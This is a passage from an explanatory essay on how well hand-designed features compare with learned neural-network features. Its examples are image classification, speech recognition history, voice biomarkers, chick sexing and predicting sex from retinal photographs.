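### A new attempt in 2025

Sen and colleagues returned to hand-designed features with more computing power and some newer ideas, computing 780 numbers for each small picture of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. HOG supplied 441 of them. Another 18 came from local binary patterns, which measure texture by recording which of a pixel's neighbours are at least as bright as it is. Most of the rest measured permutation entropy, which is higher the more irregularly brightness rises and falls along a line of pixels. A few recorded how similar neighbouring rows and columns are.

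They gave these numbers to a support vector machine, a classifier that compares a new picture with stored training examples. They computed 1,281 similar numbers for each picture in CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles.

| System | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on raw pixels | 89.7% | 57.8% |
| Support vector machine on HOG | 89.28% | 62.0% |
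| All the hand-designed features | 91.23% | 64.81% |
| One layer of learned filters | – | 79.6% |
| Neural networks | 93–94% | 92.43% |

On the clothing pictures, the whole set of features added only 1.5 percentage points to the accuracy of raw pixels (first row), and HOG alone did slightly worse than raw pixels. These pictures show each garment upright and centred on a black background, so even a single pixel is informative. For example, a dark pixel low in the middle suggests the gap between trouser legs. Good results on such pictures are therefore weak evidence that the features would work on ordinary photographs.

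On CIFAR-10 the hand-designed features helped more, but classifiers using them still got about a third of the pictures wrong. The network in the last row was pretrained on ImageNet, so the single layer of learned filters is a fairer comparison. An earlier team led by Adam Coates learned those filters by clustering small patches of the pictures, without labels, and beat the hand-designed features by almost 15 points. The best networks have exceeded 99 percent accuracy since about 2020.

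The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the number of categories is not the main difficulty. Hand-designed features did badly even with only ten categories, far fewer than Lillicrap and Kording's 30,000. The variety within each category, such as cats in every posture and light, is apparently enough to cause poor results.

Sen and colleagues call their features interpretable because each group has a known meaning. A reader can also check the written recipe for computing them in a way that isn't possible with a network's learned weights. For instance, the program computes the permutation entropy of each row forwards and backwards and combines the two. Reversing a row only renames the patterns of rising and falling, so the two values are the same unless neighbouring pixels have equal values, and much of that step is redundant.

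A person can understand what every input measures and still be unable to follow how the model reaches the label "shirt". If the support vector machine stores 10,000 of the 60,000 training pictures, it holds 7.8 million numbers, and each prediction combines 10,000 comparisons.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.43 to 93.10 percent when Sen and colleagues combined the hand-designed features with a network's own features. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of features complement each other. But they also changed the final classifier and did not report the new classifier's accuracy on the network's features alone, so it is unclear which change helped.

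### Where hand-designed features hold up

HOG is still competitive at measuring mirror symmetry. *Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring* (Woehrer, 2026) compared 13 ways to measure how symmetric a picture is about a given line. Each method had to score the true axis of symmetry higher than shifted or rotated copies of it. Woehrer graded the methods by 2 × AUC − 1, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method, which used features from a trained network, scored 0.83. HOG scored 0.80 and was about 300 times faster on an ordinary processor.

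All 13 methods follow the same formula:

symmetry = similarity between T(picture) and T(mirrored picture)

Here T is the description the method uses. Comparing raw brightness scored 0.64, so a good description matters, but the formula supplies most of the information about symmetry that a program needs, and people wrote that formula for the network too.

The small gap probably makes HOG look somewhat better than it is. The networks had learned to recognise objects, not to judge symmetry, and Woehrer leaves open whether a network trained for that would do better. Woehrer also tuned both leading methods on some of the benchmark's own pictures. When he added heavy noise to the pictures, HOG fell to 0.71 because noise creates false edges, while the network stayed at 0.84.

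A test on microscope pictures provides much weaker evidence for hand design, though its result seems equally favourable. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used pictures of cells in which researchers had disrupted one gene at a time. A good description of the pictures should give similar numbers for genes that work together. The team ranked about 270,000 pairs of genes by similarity and measured what share of known partnerships fell in the top 5 percent. Random ranking would put 5 percent of them there.

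| Description of the cells | Share of known partnerships found |
|---|---|
| Average, spread and skew of pixel brightness | 0.16 |
| CellProfiler (hand-designed measurements of cells) | 0.17 |
| Network with random weights | 0.19 |
| OpenPhenom (network trained on cell pictures) | 0.20 |

CellProfiler comes close to the trained network, but so do an untrained network and three simple statistics that ignore cell shape. The test therefore barely separates good features from bad ones. Larger private networks found about one and a half times as many partnerships as these baselines, so the images held information that all four descriptions missed.

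Svatko and colleagues tried to predict the activity of 50 genes in each small area of tumour tissue from one feature, the number of cells in that area. For colon cancer, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.30 with the measured activity, compared with 0.38 for the best network trained on tissue images. For kidney cancer, the figures were 0.11 and 0.37. One feature can therefore be quite useful in one tissue and nearly useless in another. Although this feature can be stated in words, measuring it required a trained network to find the cells.

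Symmetry resembles pitch, which de Cheveigné and Kawahara measured by comparing a recording with a shifted copy of itself. Both can be defined in terms of the signal alone, so a programmer can turn the definition into code almost directly and use good features to handle the imperfections of real data. A chair can't be defined this way, because it is something people sit on, and the shapes that allow this vary too much to be identified by comparing a picture with itself.

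Pedestrian detection is an intermediate case. "Person" has no definition in terms of pixels, but Dalal and Triggs limited the task to people standing upright, whose outlines are similar enough for a model with a few thousand weights to capture. Restricting the pose and viewpoint can make a compact model possible even where every attempt at the general task has failed. Images from a factory camera that always films the same part from the same angle are restricted in this way, unlike photographs from the web.

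## Speech: how far hand-designed features went

A consonant seems easier to define than a chair, because a speaker makes a "d" by pressing the tongue against the ridge behind the upper teeth, and English spelling treats a word as a string of such sounds. In the 1940s, researchers at Haskins Laboratories in New York wanted a machine that would turn print into sound for blinded veterans. They assumed that each consonant and vowel had its own stretch of sound, and that any other set of distinctive sounds could replace the sounds of speech.

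Shankweiler and Fowler, in *Seeking a Reading Machine for the Blind and Discovering the Speech Code*, describe how an attempt to represent letters as patterns of tones failed. People who learned the patterns managed only 4 to 10 words a minute. Listeners did far better with a spoken cipher that swapped each vowel for another vowel and each consonant for another consonant, mastering eight test words in about 15 trials.

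Unlike the tones, the cipher kept the overlap between neighboring sounds in speech. Speakers start shaping their mouths for a vowel while they are still making the consonant before it. Alvin Liberman, a psychologist at Haskins, encountered this overlap while working with a spectrogram, a picture of sound that shows time from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and stronger sound as darker. He pulled a simplified spectrogram of "never kill a snake" back and forth through a machine that turned such pictures into sound, but no stretch of it sounded like the "l" in "kill".

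### One burst, two consonants

The Haskins team then painted artificial syllables and asked people what they heard. In one set, each syllable began with a short burst of noise around 1,440 hertz, followed by a vowel that varied. Listeners mostly heard the same burst as "p" before "ee" and "oo", but as "k" before "ah".

Listeners could also hear two different sounds as the same consonant. To hear a "d" before "ee", they needed the second formant (the second-lowest resonance of the vocal tract) to rise steeply, but before "oo" they needed it to fall. Played alone, the two movements sounded like a high chirp and a low chirp, not like "d".

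Liberman and three colleagues concluded in *Perception of the Speech Code* (1967) that the cues for a speech sound vary with its neighbours, and that listeners need a special decoder to recover the sound (summarised in Liberman, 1980, *This Week's Citation Classic*). The cues also vary between speakers. A man's vocal tract is usually longer than a child's, which lowers its resonances, so one person's "e" can have nearly the same formants as another person's "a".

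The same experiments also produced some short rules. The University of Oxford's *Some Speech Perception Experiments* gives the rule for bursts. Listeners heard a high burst as "t" whatever the vowel. They heard a lower one as "k" if it was level with the vowel's second formant or slightly above it, and as "p" otherwise. The burst at 1,440 hertz fits this rule, because it is far below the second formant of "ee", far above that of "oo" and a little above that of "ah". The movements for "d" all seem to start from a point near 1,800 hertz. In both cases, a relation between two parts of the sound stays constant.

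These rules describe clean syllables from a machine with one voice, but they show that a feature that varies with context can still have a compact definition if the definition includes the context.

Shankweiler and Studdert-Kennedy, two of the 1967 paper's four authors, later decided that its main thesis was wrong. With Fowler, they argue in *Perception of the Speech Code Revisited* that each consonant and vowel is a movement of the vocal tract, and that these movements leave traces in the sound that listeners can follow without a special decoder, even where the movements overlap. If so, "the tongue tip closed here" is a real feature of the signal and easy to state in words, though an engineer would still have to write the program that extracts it.

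### Reading speech by eye

Many researchers in the 1960s thought that nobody could read a spectrogram fluently. Victor Zue, a speech scientist at MIT, spent more than 2,000 hours learning to do it. *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading* (Lamel, 1988), a thesis that Zue supervised, collects the results. In one experiment, Zue labelled the sounds in 23 unfamiliar sentences, giving up to three guesses for each sound. At least one of his guesses matched the label of at least one of three phoneticians 85 percent of the time. The phoneticians, who could listen to the recordings, agreed with each other only about 85 percent of the time.

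Lamel works through one spectrogram to show how a reader does this. It starts with a sudden release of air, followed by about 90 milliseconds of breath before the vocal cords start vibrating, which points to "p", "t" or "k". The release has energy in bands near 1,600 hertz and at almost three times that frequency. This is typical of a closure at the back of the mouth, so the sound is a "k". The later sounds are less clear. A second closure has features of both "g" and "k", and two nasal sounds could each be "n" or "m". Lamel keeps both options each time, and "consequence" is the only word in a 20,000-word dictionary that fits the resulting string.

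The skill can be taught to some extent. Five students with about ten hours of training labelled 51 percent of sounds correctly on the first guess and 83 percent within three. Lamel also tested five readers on consonants such as "b" and "k", cut from the speech of 299 people so that nobody could guess the word. Their first choices were right 73 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the neighbouring sounds. People who listened to the same clips identified 85 to 97 percent correctly.

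So the spectrogram contains most of the information, and a person can learn to find it. Lamel then tried to write the readers' knowledge down as rules. On 94 examples that people had identified correctly both by ear and from the spectrogram, the rules gave the right consonant 88 percent of the time. These were the easier examples, however, and no code computed the features. A person still described the spectrogram to the program in terms such as how strong a burst looked.

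Lamel found the work much harder than expected, mainly because readers seemed to notice and infer more than they said, even when asked to explain themselves. They could also ignore a cue that contradicted the others, but nobody knew how to write a rule for when to do so.

### FEATURE and the letters of the alphabet

A group at Carnegie Mellon University tried to write the extractors as well. Its FEATURE system, from the early 1980s, recognised single spoken letters from any speaker. Letters are hard to tell apart because B, C, D, E, G, P, T, V and Z share a vowel. According to Cole and Fanty's *Spoken Letter Recognition*, B and D differ mainly in the 20 milliseconds after the lips or tongue open and the 15 milliseconds after the vowel starts.

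A letter recogniser of this kind, described in an abstract by Brill, Phillips and colleagues (1982), first sorted the letters by vowel, using the first two formants. It then narrowed the choice through further decisions, each based on a small number of relevant features. This is close to what an interpretable model should look like, although the statistics at each branch were more elaborate than a yes-or-no test.

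| System | Letters recognised |
|---|---|
| Matching against recordings of the same speaker | 60–80% |
| FEATURE | 89% |
| Hidden Markov models (statistical models of sound sequences) | 93% |
| EAR, with 617 hand-designed features and a neural network | 96% |
| People listening to high-quality recordings | about 99% |

The first four figures come from Cole and Fanty and the last from Fanty, Cole and Roginski. Cole and Fanty warn that the laboratories used different recordings. The 93 percent system, for example, used telephone-quality recordings and also had to recognise digits. The table therefore shows that hand-designed features were competitive with statistical models on letters in 1990, but it doesn't prove that they were better.

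Cole and Fanty built EAR at the Oregon Graduate Institute. They studied pictures of the spoken letters, devised measurements to separate the confusing pairs, and tested whether each one did. Of the 617 features, 352 described the sound's strength at various frequencies, measured at the moments that mattered. Networks trained on these alone did about 10 percent worse than networks with the full set, so the expertise behind the other features was useful. Fanty and Cole (1990) report in *Speaker-independent English alphabet recognition* that adding more expert-designed features, along with a better description of the frequencies, later cut errors on the nine rhyming letters by 20 percent.

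But EAR was no longer readable. Its main network had 52 units between the 617 features and the 26 letters, so it had 617 × 52 + 52 × 26 = 33,436 weights, which would fill more than thirty pages. People had designed the features, but training determined how the network combined them.

Ordinary sentences were much harder. The Carnegie Mellon group described its attempt in *Speech Recognition*, the workshop proceedings that Baumann (1986) edited. One set of rules found each stretch of sound, and a second used features from spectrograms to label it. In 100 new sentences the rules found at least 96 percent of the sounds they were looking for, but labelling was another matter:

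| Type of sound | Right at first choice | Right within three |
|---|---|---|
| Closures and pauses | 95% | 99.5% |
| Vowels, nasals and similar | 56% | 79% |
| Stops, such as "b" and "k" | 54% | 77% |
| Fricatives, such as "s" and "f" | 51% | 74% |

The group pointed out that its method had the advantage of letting someone look at each error, see which feature had failed and add a better one. They thought they needed a further 15 to 20 percent to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

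They also gave a colleague the program's uncertain labels for 17 sentences about electronic mail and a list of the 243 words that could occur in them. The colleague worked out 98 of the 100 words. A listener who knows what people are likely to say can understand speech even from poor labels, and statistical models turned out to be very good at using this kind of knowledge.

### Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients

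The statistical systems needed features too, but much more general ones. For about three decades the usual choice was a set of numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. Steven Davis and Paul Mermelstein showed in 1980 that they worked better than several alternatives, with 95 to 96.5 percent of test words recognised for two speakers. Nobody designed them to separate B from D. The same recipe serves for every sound:

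1. Cut the recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds.
2. Measure how much energy each frame has at each frequency.
3. Add up the energy in about 26 overlapping bands, spaced evenly on the mel scale.
4. Take the logarithm of each band's energy.
5. Compress the logarithms into about 13 numbers with a cosine transform.

The mel scale approximates how far apart pitches sound to people. A common formula converts a frequency f in hertz to

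m = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700)

At 1,000 hertz, 1 + 1000/700 is about 2.43 and its logarithm is 0.385, so m is about 1,000. At 4,000 hertz, m is only about 2,146. With 26 bands between 0 and 8,000 hertz, neighbouring bands are about 75 hertz apart at the lowest frequencies and 700 hertz apart at the highest. The recipe therefore keeps more detail at low frequencies, where the formants that distinguish vowels lie, than at high ones.

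If s₁ to s_M are the logarithms for M bands, the last step computes

c_n = s₁ cos(πn(1 − ½)/M) + s₂ cos(πn(2 − ½)/M) + … + s_M cos(πn(M − ½)/M)

Suppose there are only four bands and the logarithms of their energies are 3, 3, 1 and 1, as for a vowel with most of its energy at low frequencies. Then c₁ is 2.61. For a hissing "s" with logarithms of 1, 1, 3 and 3, c₁ is −2.61. So c₁ measures the balance between low and high frequencies. If the speaker talks louder, every logarithm rises by the same amount, and c₁ doesn't change because its cosines add up to zero. Later coefficients measure finer ripples across the bands, and hardly anyone could say what a c₉ of 0.4 means.

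Dropping the finest ripples in the spectrum removes most traces of the speaker's pitch, which helps in English. Pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin, so designers often measured it separately and added it back.

The coefficients also suited the mathematics of the time. A hidden Markov model treats a word as a chain of states and gives each state a probability distribution over the numbers in a frame. Each frame has 39 numbers, made up of 13 coefficients and two sets of 13 that describe how they are changing. A bell-shaped distribution over 39 numbers needs 39 averages, 39 spreads and 741 correlations, and a recogniser had thousands of these distributions. Neighbouring bands rise and fall together, so ignoring their correlations would have been a bad approximation. The cosine transform removes most of the correlation, so engineers could leave out the 741 numbers.

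This is good evidence that features matter more than the model, at least for systems of that period. *Speech and handwriting* likewise observes that seemingly superficial changes to the first stage often helped more than deep work on the recogniser.

### What learning replaced

Learning replaced the hand-designed parts of speech recognisers from the top down, starting with the hand-written rules for labelling sounds. By 1990 Sphinx, a recogniser Kai-Fu Lee built at Carnegie Mellon with hidden Markov models, recognised about 94 percent of words correctly on a 997-word task when a simple grammar limited which word could follow which. That vocabulary was roughly the size the Feature Group had been aiming for. Sutton cites this shift from hand-written rules to learning in *The Bitter Lesson*.

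Neural networks then replaced the bell-shaped distributions. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft used one to cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Their network still took carefully prepared features of the older kind as input.

Engineers soon noticed that a network didn't need the cosine transform, since it copes with correlated inputs by itself. TIMIT, a collection of sentences read by 630 Americans, shows this step and the ones around it. The figures are error rates for single speech sounds:

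| System | Input | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, 1989 | Cepstral coefficients | about 34% |
| Hidden Markov model, best later training | Cepstral coefficients | 21.7% |
| Deep network, 6 layers | Cepstral coefficients | 22.4% |
| Deep network, 8 layers | Logarithms of the mel bands | 20.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 2020 | Raw sound wave | 8.3% |

Cepstral coefficients worked very well for the older models but were a small handicap for the deep network. With them as input, the network was slightly worse than the best older model. It outperformed that model when researchers removed the last step in computing the coefficients, though they also added two layers to the network, which may have helped.

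Most of the gain in the last row probably comes from pretraining on untranscribed speech rather than from using raw sound in place of hand-designed features. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 first trains on recordings without transcripts. It hides parts of each recording and learns to pick the right content for each gap from several candidates. It then trains on transcribed speech. With 53,000 hours of untranscribed recordings and ten minutes of transcribed ones, it reached a word error rate of 4.8 percent on clearly read audiobooks.

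Tests that change only the input show a much smaller difference. In 2015 Tara Sainath and colleagues at Google trained the same kind of network on 2,000 hours of speech, using either raw sound or mel bands, and it performed equally well with both. On audiobooks, wav2vec 2.0 reached 1.8 percent error on the clear recordings and 3.3 percent on the harder ones. Later in 2020 a Google team used the same style of training on mel bands and got 1.4 and 2.6 percent.

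Many strong recognisers therefore still start with the first four steps of the 1980 recipe. OpenAI's Whisper uses them, with 80 bands in its first versions and 128 in a later one. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen also uses them. In 2025 it averaged a word error rate of 5.6 percent over eight public test sets, with 1.6 percent on clear audiobooks and about 10 percent on recorded meetings.

Converting sound to mel bands is only a small part of recognizing speech, so the use of mel bands doesn't show that speech has a short list of good features. At 16,000 samples per second, 10 milliseconds of sound contain 160 numbers, which Whisper's recipe turns into 80. The conversion discards some detail that listeners barely notice and puts the rest in a more convenient form. None of the 80 numbers corresponds to a speech sound such as "d". Whisper's largest version uses about 1.5 billion weights to turn them into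 words.

Warden, in *The Death of Feature Engineering is Greatly Exaggerated*, makes a similar observation about photographs. A camera fills in missing colours, corrects the white balance and brightens dark areas before a network gets the "raw" pixels. Warden counts this as feature engineering. He also describes a team whose gesture recogniser lost accuracy when a new motion sensor computed its orientation differently. The team recovered much of the loss by feeding the network the sensor's more basic readings instead. People can keep or drop such a first stage for practical reasons without learning much about which features the task needs.

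The hand-designed part of speech recognition has in fact become less specific over time. EAR had measurements designed for B against V. Whisper has a description of sound in general, and everything about particular consonants is in the weights. (The tasks differ enormously, so comparing 33,436 weights with 1.5 billion says little about either design. EAR recognised 26 letters, while Whisper transcribes dozens of languages.)

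A narrow task still needs only a small model. In 2021 Byeonggeun Kim and colleagues at Qualcomm trained a network with about 9,000 weights to pick out ten spoken words, such as "yes" and "stop", from silence and other words. It was right nearly 97 percent of the time. At two bytes each, the weights would fill about nine pages, and the mel bands would need a short program as well. By the measure C(ε), recognising "yes" is therefore fairly compact at 3 percent error, much like detecting an upright pedestrian, but reading the weights would not teach a person what distinguishes "yes" from other words.

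### Listening for emotion and illness

Research on emotion and illness has kept hand-designed voice features, partly because a doctor who wants to know whether a patient's voice is getting worse has little use for 9,000 unexplained weights, and partly because recordings of patients are scarce.

The best-known small set is eGeMAPS, which Florian Eyben and a group of voice researchers published in 2016. They chose its 88 features because earlier studies or theories of how the voice works suggested they would be useful. The features include the average and spread of pitch, loudness, the formants and the length of pauses. Jitter, another of the features, is the average change in length from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next, divided by the average length of a vibration. For vibrations of 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 milliseconds, the changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.133, so jitter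 is 0.133/5.0, or about 2.7 percent. A steady vowel from a healthy speaker usually stays below about 1 percent.

Before eGeMAPS, researchers often computed as many features as they could. The ComParE set has 6,373, most of which come from applying a long list of statistics to each of a few dozen basic measurements. In Eyben and colleagues' tests on emotional speech, eGeMAPS performed nearly as well as such large sets with about a seventieth as many features. Some of its features are still hard to interpret. It includes the first four cepstral coefficients, for example, and a clinician would struggle to explain what the third one measures.

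The most encouraging result for a short list of features comes from research on Parkinson's disease. In 2009 Max Little and colleagues analysed 195 recordings of 31 people holding a vowel, 23 of whom had the disease. They tried every combination of ten measures and found four that together classified 91.4 percent of the recordings correctly. However, about 75 percent of the recordings came from patients, so calling everyone ill would score about 75 percent. Ten measures also have 1,023 possible combinations, and the best of so many will partly fit the quirks of these 31 people. The classifier that combined the four measures was not simple either.

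Dementia is a harder test for voice measures. In the 2021 ADReSSo competition, programs had to tell from a recorded picture description whether the speaker had Alzheimer's disease. The organisers' system was right for 46 of 71 people using eGeMAPS, 55 using measures of the words people said, taken from automatic transcripts, and 56 using both. The sample is small, but the order is plausible because dementia affects what people say at least as much as how they sound. Aparna Balagopalan and Jekaterina Novikova compared conventional acoustic features with features from a pretrained speech network on the same recordings. The network's features gave better and more balanced results overall, though the conventional ones gave fewer false alarms.

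Learned features can also outperform hand-designed ones by measuring something other than the voice. Johannes Wagner and colleagues found in 2022 that large speech networks had become much better at judging whether a speaker's mood was positive or negative, partly because they were using the speaker's words. When the researchers had a computer read the same sentences in a neutral voice, the networks could still partly predict the mood. That may be fine for a call centre, but it would mislead a psychiatrist who wanted to track a patient's tone of voice.

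The word measures in ADReSSo avoid this problem, because a few lines of code can count the pauses, repetitions and distinct words in a transcript, and a doctor knows what the counts mean. A speech recogniser produces the transcript, and although nobody can interpret how the recogniser works, anyone can check the transcript against the recording.

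## Whether skills that experts cannot explain can be put into words

Lamel's spectrogram readers noticed more than they could say, which fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge. Chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, were also reputed to notice more than they could say. Egg producers want to remove the males before paying to feed them, but the comb and other obvious signs appear only about a month after hatching. People in Japan worked out how to sex day-old chicks in the late 1920s. The sexer squeezes open the chick's vent and looks for about half a second at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98 percent right.

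Many chicken sexers say they don't know how they tell male chicks from female ones. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey quotes one as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

### One minute of instruction

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for a rule behind the skill. Biederman, who also argued that people recognise objects from about three dozen simple shapes, had studied a published set of 18 pictures of chicks on and off for almost twenty years without seeing what distinguished the sexes.

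The researchers visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. He circled the bead. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or curves inwards in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference. Some other sexers had partly described this difference, calling males "round" and females "pointy".

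Biederman and Shiffrar then tested 36 students and university staff who had never sexed a chick. Everyone first sorted the 18 pictures by intuition. Half of them then spent about a minute reading instructions on where to find the bead and how to judge its shape. A male's bead looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. The other half got no instructions. Both groups then sorted the pictures again in a new order. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, sorted the same pictures.

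| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices without instruction | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture, which would be 1 if they found exactly the same pictures hard, rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that the sheet described a cue the professionals use, rather than a different one that also works.

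However, the pictures' creator chose them to illustrate unusual types, so they were not a fair sample of chicks. The two most common types of each sex make up about 60 percent of chicks but only 4 of the 18 pictures. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type is, the instructed novices scored 89.8 percent, the professionals 84.1 percent and the uninstructed novices 65.3 percent.

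A photograph also makes the task harder for a professional, who would normally press on the bead to see how its shape changes. In one picture, a female's bead faces the camera and seems to bulge, and all five professionals called the bird a male. So the novices' higher score doesn't mean they could replace the professionals, who also need years of practice at handling the birds.

By the weighted figures, the rule closes about three quarters of the gap between an untrained person's accuracy and the 98 percent that a professional achieves on live chicks. This is a rough estimate, because it compares pictures with live chicks.

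The remaining quarter matters a great deal to a hatchery. In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers 1 cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each error. A sexer had to be right more than 97 percent of the time to earn anything, and one with 90 percent accuracy would have lost about 2.6 cents per chick. The professionals said they had needed two or three months to reach 95 percent accuracy and two to six years to reach their best, above 99 percent. They spent much of that time learning rare types in which the shape of the bead is hard to see. One had heard that there were more than 1,000 types of each sex.

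Chick sexing therefore has the heavy tail that Lillicrap and Kording described: one rule covers most cases, and a great many exceptions make up the rest. But those exceptions may still be describable. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types, with each one's important part marked, could greatly shorten the training. Such an album would be long but readable, like a field guide to birds.

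The rule is stated in words, not code. A person still has to find the bead and judge its shape, and Biederman and Shiffrar did not try to write a program to do this.

Horsey argues that experts in general perceive things by using separate cues without being aware of it. Good readers, for instance, feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. But when experimenters ask whether a word names a flower and then show "rows", people often say yes because it sounds like "rose", so they must be converting letters to sounds without noticing. This is good evidence about reading, but reading may be a special case, since people invented the letters and everyone knows what they are. The example doesn't show that other skills rely on cues that are as few or as easy to name.

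### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Chick sexers could point to the bead, but ophthalmologists, who had examined retinas since the mid-1800s, did not know that a retina showed the patient's sex. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on about 1.8 million photographs of the back of the eye, and it predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 for a network built with a service for people who can't program. For one test photograph, the network's prediction differed from the recorded sex but matched the person's genetic sex. Accuracy fell from 86.5 percent to 78.6 percent on photographs from a different source, an eye hospital where many patients had damage to the fovea, the small pit in the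 retina responsible for sharp vision.

Takehiro Yamashita's group in Japan tried the same task with hand-designed features. They measured about 40 properties of each photograph, including the ovalness of the optic disc (the pale spot where the nerve leaves the eye), the angles of the main blood vessels and the colours around the disc. A logistic regression on these measurements had an AUC of 0.779 for young adults.

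Korot and colleagues take the difference between 0.78 and 0.93 as a sign of the limits of features that people identify. But the methods had very unequal amounts of data. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), trained a network on a few thousand photographs, and it did worse than the regression:

| Method | Training photographs | AUC |
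|---|---|---|
| Regression on measurements chosen by people (Yamashita's group) | 111 | 0.78 |
| Network (Delavari and colleagues) | 3,306 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Network (Korot and colleagues) | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Network (Poplin and colleagues) | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |

The patients also differed in age. Those in the regression study were about 26 on average, and those in the two largest studies were in their fifties. The regression used only 111 photographs, so its true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.86. None of these studies fitted a model to the measurements from 100,000 eyes, so how well the measurements could predict with that much data is unknown.

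Delavari and colleagues also object that Yamashita's group tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. This is a fair criticism of claims about individual measurements, but it matters less for the combined AUC, because the group scored each eye with a model fitted to the other eyes.

Researchers also had doubts about the networks. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, complained that nobody had replicated Google's result and that Google had not shared its network. Some ophthalmologists had wondered whether Google's network was detecting traces of mascara. Dieck and colleagues then trained their own network, which was 82.9 percent accurate, so the effect is real, but its size varies. According to the review *Comparing code-free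 and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a network by Munk and colleagues had an AUC of only 0.80 on such photographs.

### What the network was looking at

Dieck and colleagues used their working network to test some explanations. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchy pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they would lack this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected this explanation.

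They also covered small parts of each photograph with a grey square and measured how the network's score changed. The area around the optic disc mattered most in 80 percent of 120 photographs. After viewing hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently, they noticed a difference in the angles between the blood vessels. Yamashita's group had already chosen vessel angles as a feature, so the two approaches partly agree.

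But the angle did not help people much. Dieck and colleagues put a tutorial and a quiz online, with 50 practice photographs followed by 50 for the test. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54 percent on the test, barely better than guessing. The researchers concluded that the network also uses features that are "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

Delavari and colleagues searched more systematically. They mapped the areas that most influenced their network and had it alter photographs to look more male or more female. The more male versions gained thick, vessel-like lines and a more prominent optic disc. From these pictures, the researchers listed 14 possible differences that they could measure. Nine showed up in 100 new photographs, and five of those showed up again in another 400. In both sets, men's retinas had a darker area around the optic disc, more blood vessel branches, more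 branching points, a greater total vessel length, and more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter.

The darker area is almost a feature defined in code. A program shifts the picture's average brightness to 0.5, draws a ring from the edge of the disc out to 1.4 times the disc's radius, and averages the brightness inside the ring. The rest of the procedure was less explicit, because the researchers marked the disc with software that an ophthalmologist supervised and traced the vessels with a trained network.

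All five differences are small. The ring's brightness averaged 0.669 in men and 0.682 in women, with a spread of 0.054 within each sex. Dividing the difference by the spread gives an effect size d of 0.24. If the measurements follow bell curves, the AUC of a single feature is

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 0.24, the AUC is 0.57. Several independent features work together like one feature with

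d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k²)

The five effect sizes lie between 0.19 and 0.30. If the features were independent, their combined d would be 0.55 and their AUC 0.65. Three of the features describe nearly the same thing, so the real figures are probably lower.

Matching Google's 0.97 would take more than a hundred independent features as weak as these, or about five with an effect size of 1.2. Researchers could detect an effect of 1.2 with a few dozen photographs if they thought to measure the right feature. Since several groups have looked and found only weak differences, a long list of weak features seems more likely than a short list of strong ones.

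Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, reach a similar conclusion from fundus photographs of 109 schoolchildren. When the children were nine and a half, a regression on 54 measurements predicted their sex no better than guessing. Two years later, when puberty was beginning, its AUC was 0.73, though only five of the measurements individually differed significantly between boys and girls. Yamashita and colleagues argue that networks probably do so well by combining many weak features, and that people should therefore measure as many as they can.

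### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to use their findings. A group of 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a man's eye and a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. After the training, they judged another 100 pairs.

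| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The AUC here is the probability of correctly picking the man's eye from a pair with one man's and one woman's, so a score of 66 percent corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. People therefore did about as well as a weak network, but their improvement over guessing, which gives 0.5, was only a third of the improvement Google achieved with an AUC of 0.97. The measurements by Yamashita's group gave about three fifths of Google's improvement, though a computer had to weigh them.

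It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the words. The practice pairs may have taught people cues that nobody had described, and no group practised without the presentation.

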